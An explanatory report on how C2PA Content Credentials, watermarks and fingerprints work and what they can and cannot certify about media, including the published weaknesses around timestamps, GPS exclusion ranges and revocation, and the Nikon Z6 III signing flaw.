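# What provenance records and watermarks can and cannot certify about AI-generated content

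## What signed records and watermarks are

Photographs, videos, sound recordings and some texts now carry signed records or watermarks that help people trace their *provenance*, meaning what made them, when, and what has happened to them since. A camera, editing program or AI image generator makes a signed record by logging what it did, signing the log cryptographically and attaching it to the file. A watermark is a faint pattern that a generator hides in the pixels or sound and that a matching detector can find later. The main open standard for signed records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body, and the public name for these records is Content Credentials.

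Someone who attaches such a mark *attests* or *certifies* a claim, meaning that they vouch for it in a form others can check. The claim can still be false. A reader who finds a valid mark on a picture still has to ask which claim someone vouched for and how trustworthy they are, and the answers depend on how the marks work.

### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A cryptographic hash is a function that turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. With SHA2-256, one of the functions that C2PA uses, the string has 256 bits. The same file always gives the same string, changing a single pixel gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file that matches the first. In its public explainer, C2PA compares a file and its record to two puzzle pieces that no longer fit if either is altered. A hash alone can't show that a file is unaltered,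 because anyone who alters the file can also replace the hash with a new one.

A digital signature solves that problem with two matching numbers, a private key that the signer keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. Signing software hashes the message and combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can then check that the private key was used to sign this exact message, but cannot use the public key to make a new signature. This assumes that nobody can break the underlying mathematics. C2PA plans to add ML-DSA, a family of signature methods designed to withstand quantum computers, once the common software libraries support it.

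A public key is a number and doesn't identify its holder. A certificate is a small file that pairs the key with its holder's name. A certificate authority, an organisation that checks such pairings, signs the file. That authority may hold a certificate from a higher authority, and so on up to one that the checking software already accepts. C2PA (2025) defends its choice of this arrangement by pointing out that web browsers and PDF readers have relied on it for decades.

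The software that checks a record is a *validator*, and the list of authorities it accepts is its *trust list*. In C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026), "valid" means that the record and the file are intact, though the signer may not be on the trust list. "Trusted" means that the signer is on the list as well, so the word describes a certificate. The World Privacy Forum, a privacy research group, similarly observes that C2PA does not set out to judge whether content is trustworthy, yet contains a technical trust model in which certified authorities decide which signals count as trusted.

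### Records, watermarks and fingerprints

Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a flooded street with a camera that supports the standard. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, works through a case like this. The camera creates a signed record called a *C2PA manifest*. It contains *assertions*, which are single statements such as which camera took the picture, along with a thumbnail and the hashes that bind the photograph to the record. Every manifest must have an assertion that lists actions, such as "created" or "edited", and another called the *hard binding*, a hash that ties the record to the exact file. A structure called the claim joins the assertions together, and the camera signs the claim. An image generator does much the same but includes an assertion that a generative model made the picture. If the photographer later crops the photograph in an editor that supports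 the standard, the editor adds to its history by writing a new manifest that contains the old one.

Cameras wrote metadata into image files long before C2PA existed. EXIF fields hold details such as the exposure and the time, and IPTC fields, named after the International Press Telecommunications Council, hold captions and credits. Anyone can rewrite these fields with free software and leave no trace. C2PA lets a tool copy them into the manifest, where a later change would break the signature and a reader can attribute them to the signer. Copying the fields does not make them more accurate, so a camera with its clock set wrong will sign the wrong time.

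A signed record is stored alongside the content, so it is lost when someone takes a screenshot or exports the file with a program that discards metadata. Watermarks are one way around this because they are part of the content itself. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), describes the usual design, in which an encoder makes changes to the content too small for people to notice and a decoder recovers the signal, even from an altered copy. A "fragile" watermark is instead designed to break at the slightest edit, which reveals tampering. A watermark can hold only a little data, often just an identifier that links to a fuller record in a database. Visible watermarks, such as a logo in the corner, belong to a different class because novices can remove or forge them.

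According to the press council IPTC (2026), Google puts both a C2PA record and its own hidden watermark, SynthID, in images generated by its Gemini model, and OpenAI has announced that it will adopt SynthID alongside C2PA. Text is harder to mark. Young and colleagues note that paraphrasing can defeat every text watermark and that detection gets worse on short passages. Still, Masnick (2026) reports in *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* that European Union rules led Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to watermark AI-generated text.

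Watermarks also depend on keeping the algorithm secret, whereas a digital signature's method is public and only its key is secret. IPTC argues that publishing a watermark's algorithm makes the watermark easy to reverse-engineer, so the serious systems are proprietary. Adobe's TrustMark is open, but IPTC considers it good only against accidental loss of a record.

A *fingerprint* adds nothing to the content. A program computes a compact description from the pixels or the sound and looks for a near match in a database, much as a music-matching service identifies a song from a short sample. Unlike cryptographic hashes, fingerprints of two similar pictures should be similar. This helps in tracing copies, but it also means that unrelated pictures can have matching fingerprints. That is one reason Young and colleagues recommend that a person review the matches, and why they rule out fingerprints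 as a basis for high-confidence public results. When a validator uses a watermark or a fingerprint to find a record that somebody stripped from a file, the link is a *soft binding*. C2PA calls the full combination of record, watermark and fingerprint Durable Content Credentials.

People often confuse these with *AI detectors*, which are classifiers that guess from appearance whether content is synthetic and need no mark. *Content Credentials* (2025), a guide from the US National Security Agency and its Australian, British and Canadian counterparts, calls detection a passive approach and predicts a permanent cat-and-mouse game with the makers of fakes. A C2PA validator instead reads what the creator or publisher put in the file and checks that nobody has changed it, so it provides no information about an AI image that never received a mark.

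### Where the standard came from and who uses it

C2PA grew out of two earlier projects, the Content Authenticity Initiative, led by Adobe, and Project Origin, led by Microsoft and the BBC. The Content Authenticity Initiative began in 2019 and still promotes the technology and builds free tools for it. C2PA (2021) announced its founding on 22 February 2021 and listed Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and the image-verification company Truepic as founders. According to Young and colleagues, Microsoft's researchers first wanted to certify that news from a trusted source reached its audience untampered, and disclosure of AI-generated content came later. The same type of signed record is now used both to certify a broadcaster's footage and to mark an image as synthetic.

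The first full specification appeared in January 2022. According to C2PA's timeline, Google, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon joined its steering committee during 2024, and TikTok followed in July 2026. By then, OpenAI, Google, Adobe and Microsoft were embedding Content Credentials in AI-generated content, and Leica, Nikon, Canon and Sony had put the technology into some cameras. France Télévisions was also signing its daily news broadcasts, according to IPTC. LinkedIn shows a small "cr" icon on images that carry a valid record. TikTok reads the records on upload and uses them to label AI content. C2PA (2026) reports that TikTok has labelled more than 3 billion pieces of content as AI-generated, but that total also includes labels from watermarks and from creators.

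C2PA (2026) stated in February that more than 6,000 members and affiliates "have live applications" of Content Credentials. The Content Authenticity Initiative reports the same figure for its whole membership in *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026*, so the number probably counts everyone who joined the community, many of whom may not have deployed anything. A stricter measure is C2PA's conformance programme, which assesses products against the standard and a set of security requirements. By 14 May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed it.

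In September 2026 Apple introduced Reference Image, an optional mode on the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max in which the camera sensor signs the pixel data. Apple (2026) argues that C2PA systems sign too late, after a chain of software has processed the picture.

### Five properties of a picture

People who look for a mark usually want to know whether a picture is "real", but that word covers several questions. For example, a picture of a flooded street captioned "Mill Road this morning" could be a photograph taken there that morning, an AI-generated image, or a real photograph of a flood in another town years ago.

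*Integrity* means that the file, or its record, has not changed since somebody signed it. All three pictures can have it. An AI image has integrity if it is unchanged since the generator signed it, and so does the old photograph if the false caption is in the social media post and not in the file.

*Origin* means which system, device or organisation produced or signed the content. It distinguishes the AI image from the two photographs, but not the photographs from each other unless the record also contains a date or place and the reader checks it.

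*Authorization* means that the named organisation or person approved the making or release of the content. If the picture bears the crest of the city's emergency office, the camera's signature is no evidence that the office saw it.

*Consent* means that the people depicted, or the owners of the material used, agreed to that use. A woman shown wading through water may never have agreed to appear, and the AI image may be a reworked photograph whose owner was never asked.

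*Truthfulness* means that what the content shows or says matches what happened. The old photograph with the new caption fails on truthfulness, and perhaps on nothing else. The AI image is harder to judge because its caption is true if Mill Road did flood that morning, although no camera recorded the water in the picture.

### From a valid signature to a true statement

When a file passes a validator's checks, the reader learns that key K signed statement p about file F. For the flooded street, p might be "a camera captured this image". C2PA attributes to the signer only the assertions that the manifest lists as created by the signer, not the "gathered" assertions it may also hold. Even when p is the signer's own assertion, K's signature does not establish that p is true.

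Notaries make the same distinction. According to the California Secretary of State, every notary's certificate of acknowledgment must have a boxed notice at the top stating that the notary verifies only the identity of the person who signed, and "not the truthfulness, accuracy, or validity of that document". The same notice must appear on a jurat, the form for sworn statements, even though the signer has sworn that the contents are true. In C2PA, the certificate authority corresponds to the notary, and the signer corresponds to the person who signs the document. The comparison makes C2PA's checks seem slightly stronger than they are, because a notary deals with one document at a time, whereas a certificate authority examines a product when it issues the certificate, and the product may then sign millions of files that the authority never sees.

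To get from the signature to p, a reader needs four more premises.

1. *Control.* The named signer controlled K. If a thief has extracted the key from a camera, the thief can sign an AI image of Mill Road as a camera capture, and the signature will verify.
2. *Position.* The signer was in a position to know p.
3. *Honesty.* The signer was honest and its device unmanipulated.
4. *Reading.* The reader takes p to mean what it says, and no more.

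The position premise fails more easily than it seems to. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers on the forums Hacker News and Reddit raised the problem of photographing a screen. Apple promises that a reference image is a real photograph from a real iPhone sensor, taken between two recorded times. A photograph of a monitor displaying an AI-generated flood would meet every part of that promise, because the camera could record the light reaching its sensor but could not detect what was giving off the light. Editing software can be in an even weaker position. If somebody crops a picture in a program that ignores the standard and then opens it in one that supports it, the signer of the new record also implicitly attests to the crop, according to C2PA, even though that signer's software never observed it.

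A device can be manipulated even if its owner is honest. Apple describes how an attacker can either inject false pixel data between the sensor and the processor, or compromise the operating system so that it alters the picture before it is signed. In both cases the key is where it should be and the signature is valid, but p is false. Young and colleagues conclude that conventional offline cameras and recorders cannot support high-confidence results unless their hardware includes a secure enclave, a protected area that the rest of the system cannot tamper with.

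A reader can misread a record and draw a false conclusion even when p is true. C2PA's glossary uses "authenticity" for facts that software can cryptographically verify as untampered. In everyday English, an authentic picture of a flood shows a flood that happened. A reader who sees the word beside the old photograph and takes it in the everyday sense will form a false belief about Mill Road, although the record contains no false assertion.

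A reader who is 95% sure of each of these four premises, given the ones before it, is only about 81% sure of all four. If one of them fails, p may still be true, but the signature is no longer a good reason to believe it.

A watermark detector reports, with some chance of error, that a certain pattern is present. Unlike a signed record, a watermark gives the reader no signed statement to examine. To conclude that "Google's system made or altered this image", the reader has to know from other sources who uses that pattern and whether anyone else could have copied it.

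## Integrity: whether the file and its record have been changed

A valid mark is better evidence of integrity than of any other property, because a reader's software can test integrity by calculation, using only the file, its record and the signer's public key. This works for signed records but not for most watermarks, which survive changes to the file and so can't show that it is unchanged.

### From the camera to a signed file

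Under version 2.3 of the C2PA technical specification (January 2026), a camera that photographs the flooded street goes through six steps.

1. *Assertions.* The camera writes its statements about the picture, such as its own model name and the action "created", and adds a thumbnail.
2. *Hard binding.* It hashes the bytes of the file and stores the result in one more assertion. An ordinary manifest must have exactly one hard binding.
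3. *Claim.* It lists all the assertions in the claim, with a hash of each.
4. *Signature.* It signs the claim with its private key and adds its certificate, along with those of any intermediate authorities.
5. *Timestamp.* If it has a connection, it sends a hash of the signature to a time-stamping authority, a service that signs the hash together with the current time. C2PA encourages this step but doesn't require it.
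6. *Embedding.* It places the manifest in the file.

The hard binding can't cover the whole file, because the manifest sits inside the file and contains the file's hash. A hash of every byte would have to cover itself. The camera therefore reserves a stretch of the file for the manifest and hashes the rest. C2PA calls any stretch that the hash skips an *exclusion range*. Because the camera can't know the manifest's exact length before signing it, it reserves more room than it needs and fills the remainder with zeros. C2PA acknowledges that an attacker might replace some of this padding without changing the hash, so it tells validators to reject a file if the manifest's exclusion range contains anything except the manifest and clearly marked padding.

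The whole scheme fits in a few symbols. Let F be the bytes of the file, E the excluded bytes, H the hash function, and A₁, A₂ and so on the assertions. The camera and the time-stamping authority then produce four values:

- h = H(F without E), which the camera stores in the hard binding
- C = the claim, which contains H(A₁), H(A₂) and so on
- S = the camera's signature on C
- T = the authority's signature on H(S) and the time t

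If anyone changes a byte of the file outside the excluded ranges, the recorded hash of the file no longer matches. If anyone changes an assertion, it no longer matches its hash in the claim, and if they change the claim, the signature fails. But the signature does not cover the timestamp or any excluded bytes outside the manifest, and two of the weaknesses that researchers demonstrated in 2026 follow directly from this.

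### What an edit does to the record

When somebody crops the photograph in an editor that supports the standard, the editor hashes the cropped file and writes a new manifest. It keeps the old manifest as the record of an *ingredient*, C2PA's word for earlier content used in a newer file. The new manifest goes last, which makes it the "active" one. C2PA recommends making a manifest only at significant moments, such as creation or export, because each one needs a signature, so an hour of retouching should produce only one new manifest.

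Only the active manifest has a hard binding that a validator can test. After a photo is cropped, the camera's hash still refers to the uncropped picture, so someone with only the cropped file doesn't have the pixels needed to check it. The editing software therefore validates the original on import and stores the result in the new manifest. A reader can test the cropped picture directly but has to rely on that stored result for whether the original was intact.

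People sometimes need to remove part of a record. C2PA gives the example of a human rights organisation that receives footage of police violence and deletes the details that identify the person who filmed it. An editor may delete an assertion from an earlier manifest if the new claim lists the deletion. The old claim still contains the hash of the missing assertion, so its signature still verifies, although nobody can read the assertion. C2PA forbids deleting hard bindings or lists of actions. An intact record can therefore have gaps, but a reader can see where they are and what type of information was removed.

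### What a validator does

A validator starts by finding the active manifest. It must look for a valid timestamp before it follows the chain of certificates from the signer to its trust list. If it finds one, it checks whether the certificate was in force at that time, and otherwise whether it is in force today. It checks the signature against the public key in the certificate and may also check whether the issuer has revoked the certificate. It hashes each assertion again and compares the result with the hash in the claim, and it examines the manifests of the ingredients. To check the file itself, it hashes everything except the excluded bytes and compares the result with the hash in the hard binding.

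Each check produces a code for success, failure or "information". Only a failure code leads the validator to reject the manifest. If the validator skips the revocation check, or finds that the hash excluded parts of the file other than the manifest, C2PA classifies either case as information, so the file can still pass.

The validator then assigns a state to the record. A record is "Well-Formed" if it follows the format and has the required assertions. It is "Valid" if the signature also verifies, the certificate was in force and the validator has not found it revoked. It is "Trusted" if the certificate also leads to the trust list. The file itself is a "Valid asset" if its record is at least Valid and the bytes that the hard binding covers are unchanged. C2PA advises software not to display information from records or files that fall short of Valid. Software that does so anyway must warn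 the reader and must not attribute the information to the signer.

### One changed pixel

Suppose somebody opens the signed photograph in a program that ignores the standard, brightens one pixel of the floodwater and saves the file with the old manifest still in it. The edit changes the file's hash, so it no longer matches the one in the hard binding, and the validator returns a failure code for a mismatch. The camera's signature still verifies, because nobody changed the claim. Together, the two results show that the record is genuine but doesn't match this file.

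The validator returns the same code however the file changed, whether somebody pasted in a picture of a different street or a messaging app shrank the photograph. C2PA points out that a mismatch can also mean that the software found the wrong manifest. A mismatch is weak evidence of deception because ordinary handling routinely causes it. A match is very strong evidence that the covered bytes are the ones the camera hashed, since the chance that an unrelated file would match by accident is 1 in 2²⁵⁶, or roughly 1 in 10⁷⁷.

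A forger who wants the brightened picture to pass could replace the hash in the hard binding, but the changed assertion would no longer match the claim. If the forger corrects the claim as well, the camera's signature fails, and only the holder of the camera's key could make a new one. The forger could sign with a different key, which would make the record consistent, but under a different certificate. Deleting the manifest is easier. A file without one has no checks to fail, and C2PA states that its design offers no protection against complete removal.

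### The record, the covered bytes and the whole file

People who say that a signed photograph "has not been changed" may mean that its record is intact, that the hashed bytes are intact, or that the whole file is intact, including any captions and coordinates stored beside the image. A match in the hard binding shows only that the hashed bytes are intact, and a photograph can pass every check even if its GPS coordinates are false.

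*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) tests how far the standard protects each of these. Most of the team works at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC). Krawetz runs the image-forensics company Hacker Factor, and one author works at the US National Security Agency. According to UMBC's *Talk* (2026), the notice for a seminar the team gave in February, the researchers read the specification closely, ran example files through several public validators, and examined how Google's Pixel 10 phone signs its photographs. They also built formal models of the exchange between the signing device, the time-stamping authority and the validator, and analysed them with a program called the Cryptographic Protocol Shapes Analyzer. Such tools assume an attacker who can intercept and replace messages but can't break the cryptography. Given what one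 party has observed, the program works out what the other parties must have done.

The team judged C2PA against five security goals.

1. *Claim integrity.* Validators can detect tampering with the record.
2. *Weak file integrity.* Validators can detect changes to the bytes outside the exclusion ranges.
3. *Timestamp agreement.* The signing device and the validator agree on the timestamp.
4. *Validator consistency.* Validators that use the same version and the same trust lists reach the same verdict.
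5. *Strong file integrity.* Validators can detect a change to any part of the file.

According to Golaszewski and colleagues, C2PA claims to provide only two of the five properties, claim integrity and weak file integrity. They argue that any such system needs all five and conclude that C2PA achieves none.

That verdict is harsher than the evidence on claim integrity and weak file integrity suggests. The formal models showed strong agreement between device and validator on the assertions, and the February notice accepted that C2PA makes its assertions tamper-evident. The April white paper counts both goals as failures because validators need not check for revoked certificates. An attacker with a stolen key can therefore sign a false record that passes. This is a serious problem about who held the key, but it doesn't let anyone else alter an honest record unnoticed. None of the white paper's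 four worked examples shows anyone changing the pixels of a signed photograph without the validator noticing. The examples cast much more doubt on the recorded place and date.

### The place: bytes that the hash leaves out

Google (2025) presents the Pixel 10 as a step towards separating media that come with verifiable proof of how they were made from media that don't. The phone's camera app attaches Content Credentials to every JPEG it captures. On the Pixel 10 Pro, the camera puts the GPS position in an exclusion range. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the position in one such photograph and opened it in Proofmode Verify, a validator that had passed C2PA's conformance programme. The validator didn't detect the change and displayed the false location.

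The exclusion is meant to protect privacy. A photographer may want to publish a picture without revealing where they live, and if the hash covered the coordinates, removing them would break the hard binding. The exclusion lets the owner delete the coordinates, but it also lets anyone replace them. The researchers propose additional signatures instead. If the camera signed the location separately, for example, an owner could delete it, but nobody could substitute another location unnoticed.

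C2PA partly addresses this with its rule that signers vouch only for their own assertions. It uses this case as an example. A signer is not responsible for the accuracy of a GPS position in EXIF metadata, even when the hash covers it, but does vouch for the position if the camera copies it into one of its own assertions. On this reading, the phone never certified the false location. But a reader who sees a map position beside a valid signature on a validator's screen has no reason to know that. The rules also require a validator to return an informational code when it finds an extra exclusion range, but this helps only if the software shows the reader that code.

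In the flooded street example, someone could change the coordinates from another town to Mill Road without invalidating the signature. A reader who wants to rely on the location needs to find it in a signed assertion. Version 2.3 advises signing software to cover ordinary metadata with the hash "where possible", but it also extends exclusion ranges to *box-based* hashing, which hashes a file's named sections separately and is the method C2PA prefers for JPEG.

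### The date: timestamps and expiry

A time-stamping authority signs a hash of the camera's signature, so it can sign only after the camera has. This order also suits cameras that are offline when they take a picture, since another tool can add the timestamp later. But nothing the camera signed refers to the timestamp, and Golaszewski and colleagues found that an attacker could replace it without detection. Validators displayed the altered date without warning that it might not be the original, and some accepted conflicting timestamps as valid.

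A timestamp proves that the signature existed at time t, so the camera signed at t or earlier. If the authority is honest, a later replacement is also correct, since the signature still exists. But if a validator displays the date in a way that suggests when the photograph was taken, replacing the timestamp can make an old picture look newer, so someone could pass off last year's flood as this morning's. Replacement can't make a new picture look older unless the authority backdates the timestamp. C2PA also requires the timestamp to fall within the signing certificate's validity period, which limits how far the date can move.

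A camera can also record the date inside the signed data, either in an assertion or as a "claimed time of signing". An attacker can't change that date without invalidating the signature, but the date is only as accurate as the camera's clock. C2PA lets a validator check that the claimed time is no later than the trusted timestamp. A replacement timestamp passes this check because it is later than the original. The researchers recommend putting evidence of the time into signed assertions so that the signature protects it.

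Timestamps also allow a record to remain valid after its certificate expires. Without one, a manifest stops being valid when the certificate expires. With a valid timestamp, the validator uses the attested time instead of today's date, and C2PA says that validation can continue indefinitely. Golaszewski and colleagues describe an image from a C2PA pilot run by Arizona's Secretary of State. The image validated in January 2025 but failed a year later in the Content Authenticity Initiative's Verify tool and a similar Adobe tool, although the file had not changed. The researchers attribute such failures partly to expired certificates and compare them with US retention rules, which require 22 months for federal election records, 25 months for certain financial records and two years for political advertisements.

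An archivist who opened the Arizona file in 2026 would see a failed check even though the file had not been altered. Anyone who reads "invalid" as "tampered with" would wrongly reject it, so readers need to see why the check failed. C2PA has separate codes for an expired certificate and a changed file. A trusted timestamp is the archivist's best protection, but an attacker can replace it unnoticed. If the replacement's date is later but still within the certificate's lifetime, the record remains valid, so this weakness threatens the date more than the record's validity.

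### Validators that disagree

The researchers gave the same images to several widely used validators and got contradictory results. One tool would report an image as valid and another as invalid, and the tools also differed on whether an image was AI-generated. The study found contradictions between validators that had passed C2PA's conformance programme, which, according to Content Authenticity Initiative staff, ensures that implementations "behave consistently and predictably".

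Two validators could follow C2PA's rules correctly and still give different verdicts on the flooded street. A validator must support at least one version of the specification. If it meets a construct from a version it doesn't support, it may ignore that part and process the rest as though the part were absent. The rules allow this so that old software can read at least part of a new record. Users can also add their own certificate authorities to the trust list, and an offline validator can't look up revocations. A verdict of "valid" therefore means little unless the reader knows which tool gave it, with which trust list and on what date.

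According to UMBC's February notice, another cause was that manifests did not include the version of the specification they followed. Validators had to guess which rules applied. Version 2.3 added a field for the version number, but it is optional, and C2PA says validators can ignore it.

### What has changed since the study

The technical study examined version 2.2 of the specification, from May 2025. The researchers say version 2.3 and the Pixel 10 Pro adopted some of their suggestions. They had criticised Google's first Pixel 10 software for leaving important EXIF metadata out of the signed claims. The Pixel 10 Pro photograph in their April white paper still had its GPS position in an exclusion range. They write that version 2.4, which C2PA published in April 2026, addresses none of their concerns.

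C2PA does not appear to have published a reply to the study. When it announced version 2.3, C2PA wrote in general terms that it had updated how it validates data and detects tampering. The text of version 2.3 supports several of the researchers' points. It places the timestamp in a part of the signature structure that the camera's signature doesn't cover, allows exclusion ranges for metadata, and makes the online revocation check optional. C2PA could reasonably argue that each of these was a deliberate tradeoff for privacy or offline use.

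Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on C2PA yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. Their results support that advice when a record's date, location or long-term survival matters. The results give much less reason to doubt a match on the image data itself, if the signing key was safe.

### An unchanged file with a false statement

Even if C2PA adopted all of the researchers' recommendations, so that the hash covered the whole file, nobody could replace a timestamp and all validators agreed, a photograph with a false caption could still pass every check. Someone could take the old photograph of a flood in another town, open it in an editor that supports the standard and type "Mill Road this morning" into the caption field. On export, the editor would hash the file with the caption in it and sign the record. The file would then pass every check until someone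 altered it.

The hash shows only whether the file has changed since signing, and the caption was already false by then. C2PA (2025) states that its records do not establish whether provenance data is "true", only whether it is well-formed and free from tampering. If a reader corrected the caption in a program that ignores the standard, the accurate version would fail validation, while the false one would still pass.

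## Origin by signature: which device, program or organisation signed the file

A file from any source can match its provenance record, so a reader who wants to know its origin has to check whose key made the signature. If the signature is valid and the certificate leads to a trust list, somebody used a key that a certificate authority had certified for a particular product. A signature establishes origin only in this sense. It doesn't show whether the product's statements about the picture are true. In 2025, for example, a Nikon camera signed an AI-generated image.

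A signature rarely identifies a person. According to C2PA's *FAQs*, to protect creators' privacy, the core specification does not attribute content to individuals or organisations. *C2PA & CAWG* (Perry and Scouten, 2025) describes two parties who can each sign and take responsibility. The first is the "claim generator", the camera or program that builds the record, which can describe what it is able to observe, such as the edits it made or the time of capture. The second is a named photographer or newsroom, who can add their own signature, which bears on authorisation. A camera's signature on the picture of the flooded street therefore identifies the camera but not the person holding it.

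### How a key comes to be trusted

Anyone can use free software to create a pair of keys in seconds and write a certificate that names a famous camera maker as their holder. A forger can't easily get a certificate from an authority that validators already accept, so evidence of origin is only as reliable as the validator's trust list.

For several years C2PA used an unofficial, internally maintained list, the Interim Trust List, which determined which signers the public Verify website displayed as known. It mixed certificate authorities with the certificates of individual signers. C2PA added an official trust list to its specification in January 2024 but kept using the interim one, which it froze on 1 January 2026. The official list that replaces it contains only certificate authorities, which must follow a published policy when they issue certificates.

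The changeover is gradual. Certificates on the interim list still work until they expire, and anything a company signed with one while it was in force stays valid under the older rules. Validators may use both lists as long as they tell users which one a signer came from, but C2PA does not require them to accept the old one. After the freeze, the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists* still described Verify as relying on the interim list. One tool may therefore recognise the signer of a photograph from 2025 while another that also follows the rules does not.

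Under the new arrangement, a camera maker first puts its product through C2PA's conformance programme. It can then get certificates from an authority on the trust list, which may ask each device for proof of its condition, such as a report signed by the device's security chip. One vendor's press release, *SSL Begins Issuing Production-Ready C2PA-Conformant Certificates*, lists Truepic and the video company Vbrick among the vendor's customers. According to Perry and Scouten, certificates have carried a C2PA-specific usage code since July 2025, so they don't work for other purposes.

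### What the conformance programme checks

A company that wants its camera or editing program on C2PA's list of conforming products signs a legal agreement and sends in diagrams and documentation. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*, it also completes a security template explaining how the product generates and stores its keys and resists misuse. Programme staff then work through any open questions with the company. The security requirements address threats including stolen keys, misuse of genuine signing software, and tampering with a picture or its assertions before the software signs them.

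The programme has two *assurance levels*. A higher level means more confidence that what the product signs reflects its intended behaviour. C2PA sets a maximum level for each product based on its design. When a device applies for a certificate, the certificate authority considers the design and the device's current condition, then writes that maximum or a lower level into the certificate. If somebody tampers with the device a month later, it still holds the certificate issued when it was intact.

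Google's Pixel 10 was the first device to reach the highest level, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust*. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the GPS position recorded by a Pixel 10 Pro, a phone from the same family, and a validator did not detect the change. The two facts are compatible because the level describes how well a product protects the signing process and has little to do with which data the signature covers.

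C2PA says in its FAQs that products in the programme "meet stringent technical and security requirements" and that the programme's administrators vet them. But in their full study, Golaszewski and colleagues at UMBC write that the programme certifies products "without technical review or defined requirements". In a shorter white paper, they add that certification rests largely on what companies report about themselves and that nobody examines a product's functions or source code.

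The programme's own presenters support much of this criticism. Perry and Scouten's slides from November 2025 list "self-assertion" as the basis of the first release. They schedule independent attestation and four levels for version 1.0, tentatively dated "2Q2026?". Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025), a summary of a talk by Perry, explains that the programme started with self-assertion because audits are complex and the organisers wanted to launch quickly. On this evidence, "vetted" mainly means that staff have read documents the applicant wrote.

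The UMBC team's phrase about undefined requirements is too broad for cameras and image generators, because C2PA publishes security requirements for them. It fits validators better, and the white paper makes the point only about them. Validators must give correct results under the specification but have no security requirements of their own. The study examined version 0.1 of the programme, so independent audits would answer part of the criticism.

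A product's place on C2PA's list still has some value, because the company has signed a contract and C2PA can remove the product. But it is not evidence that anyone has tried to make the product sign something it shouldn't.

### The Nikon Z6 III

A photographer ran that kind of test on a Nikon camera in September 2025. On 27 August Nikon had released firmware for the Z6 III, a mirrorless camera, that introduced the Nikon Authenticity Service, which loads a C2PA certificate onto the camera. The service was still in beta, and Nikon aimed it mainly at media organisations and creators who need "a high level of trustworthiness in their work".

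*Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (PetaPixel, 2025) describes how Adam Horshack got a Nikon Z6 III to sign a picture taken with a different camera. He had two Z6 IIIs and enabled signing on only one. He used the other to photograph a graphic with the words "Hacked by Horshack!". He then used that picture as a layer in the signing camera's multiple exposure mode, which overlays several frames, and added only a black frame. The camera signed the combined picture, which passed the Content Authenticity Initiative's online check.

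Nikon confirmed the fault on 4 September and had suspended the service by 5 September, when Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025) published the company's notice. In the following weeks, Horshack got the camera to sign an entirely AI-generated image of a pug in a pilot's uniform flying an airliner. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), the signed picture was a one-to-one digital copy of the AI original, so he had not photographed a screen.

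In the third week of September, Nikon emailed registered users to say that it would invalidate every certificate it had loaded onto cameras between the launch and the suspension. It wrote that the credentials on their pictures "cannot be used as proof of provenance". Photographers who had done nothing wrong also lost their credentials, because Nikon withdrew the certificate of every camera that could have been misused. A camera that held a certificate could keep signing pictures until its owner next connected it to Nikon's cloud service, which deleted the certificate.

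Horshack did not break any cryptography, as PetaPixel and heise's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* both point out. The signature was sound and the key never left the camera, so the premise that the named signer controlled the key held. The premise that failed was that the signer could tell what it was signing. The signing software accepted a finished picture as a camera capture without checking that the pixels had come through the lens.

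Horshack got a genuine camera to sign a false record, which was easier than forging a signature. C2PA's FAQs state that faking Content Credentials would require breaking current cryptographic standards, which they call infeasible, but that is a fair description only of forging a signature.

The maker could have closed this route by having the camera refuse unsigned pictures as layers, as PetaPixel suggested, or by not signing multiple exposures at all, as Horshack suggested. A maker has to apply the same care to every function that can bring outside pixels into a camera, and someone reviewing the camera's documentation could easily miss one.

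### Why a revoked certificate still passed

A certificate authority can *revoke* a certificate, or withdraw it before its expiry date, but this only helps if validators check for it. C2PA makes the online check optional to protect privacy, since a query about a certificate could show the authority which signer's files somebody is looking at. It also forbids the main alternative, a published list of all revoked certificates. Golaszewski and colleagues object that lists protect privacy better, because a validator can download the whole list and search it without revealing which certificate it is checking.

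C2PA also recommends that the signing software fetch the certificate's revocation status and put it in the record, so the reader doesn't have to look it up. This helps when somebody misuses a key after its certificate has been revoked, but it would not have exposed the images Horshack signed before Nikon acted, because their certificate had not yet been revoked.

In September 2025 Horshack found that the available validation tools did not check for revocation by default. When he forced the check, his images correctly failed. Nikon could not change those defaults, and on 21 September he asked the developers of c2patool, an open-source program for reading and writing provenance records, to make it run the check by default.

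More than six months after the revocation, Golaszewski and colleagues checked the signed AI image of a pug with two validators that had passed the conformance programme. Adobe's Inspect tool reported the signature as valid, and a tool called Verifieddit reported it as invalid. Neither mentioned that Nikon had revoked the certificate, so a user of Inspect would have trusted the image.

The UMBC team dates the revocation to November 2025, but PetaPixel had already reported in September that the images failed a forced check. An interval of more than six months before the white paper's date, 23 April 2026, also fits September better than November.

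An optional revocation check is easy to make compulsory, but validators would still need to know which signatures a revocation affects. An older edition of C2PA's security guidance states that records can be validated indefinitely, even if the certificate is later revoked, and that a revocation can apply to only some signatures, depending on their timestamps. This makes sense if, for example, a thief steals a key in June, because the owner's signatures from May are still good.

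The Nikon fault existed from the first day of the service, so even the earliest signatures were unsafe. A validator that accepted everything signed before the date Nikon acted would accept the pug image permanently. The authority therefore has to backdate the revocation to the start of the fault, and the validator has to apply that date.

Young and colleagues point out that even a careful validator can warn the public about a stolen certificate only if the theft is known, so someone has to report it first.

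### Data centres, phones, PCs and cameras

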